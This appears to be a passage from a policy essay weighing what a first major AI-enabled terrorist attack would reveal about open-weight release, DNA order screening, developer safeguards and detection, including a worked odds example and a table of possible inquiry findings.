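A serious attack would provide evidence on these questions. In *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published by the Belfer Center in October 2026, Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock and Antonia Juelich imagine that such an attack has happened and ask which decisions made it possible. They end with nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terrorist attack. Casper told Pazzanese (2026), in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, that "major" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

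One assumption is that the harm will come through biology, chemistry or hacking, the areas that AI companies and government institutes mainly test. If the attack is biological, investigators can check whether a DNA supplier received an order and how it responded. A failure by a supplier that didn't screen orders would strengthen the case for mandatory screening, while an attack that needed no ordered DNA would weaken the case for relying on screening. If AI instead helps someone plan a mass shooting or an ordinary bombing, both the tests and most of the chokepoints will have been aimed at the wrong threats. To test this assumption fairly, researchers would have to count every major AI-assisted attack, since a study limited to cyber, biological and chemical attacks would miss the rest.

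Casper also expects the attacker to use either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded hosted one. This prediction is hard to disprove, because it excludes only well-safeguarded hosted models, and people may decide after an attack that the safeguards were poor. Learning which of the two the attacker used would be more informative. The use of an open-weight model would support limits on release, provided that the attacker couldn't have managed without it. The use of a hosted model would suggest that better safeguards and monitoring by developers were more urgent.

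Investigators may not be able to tell whether an attacker used a hosted model or a local copy of an open-weight one. Suppose they would identify the model in 90 percent of attacks that used a hosted model and 50 percent of those that used a local copy, and that the two kinds of attack are equally common. If they found clear signs of AI but could not identify the model, the odds would be 5 to 1 that it was a local copy. Failure to identify the model is therefore some evidence of open-weight misuse, but not proof.

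An inquiry into a major attack could also examine facts that bear more directly on the dispute:

| What an inquiry might find | What it would support |
|---|---|
| The attacker had already failed with public sources and hosted models | Limiting releases |
| Several equally capable models were already public | Hardening targets, since stopping one release would have changed little |
| A seller noticed the attacker but had nobody to tell | Better detection and reporting |
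| No purchase looked unusual before the attack | Limits or hardening, depending on the target |
| Testers found the danger during a staged release, but the developer published anyway | Binding release thresholds |
| Defenders used an open-weight model to contain the damage | Open release |

More than one of these could be true of the same attack, and a single case would be little evidence of how often each occurs. The Belfer Center's definition also leaves out most fraud, ordinary hacking and abuse imagery, which cause harm through many smaller cases. If no major attack happens, that will be only weak evidence that open release is safe, for the same reasons that weaken Nathan Lambert's observation about GLM-5.3. Before any such evidence exists, developers will have to decide whether to publish their next models.
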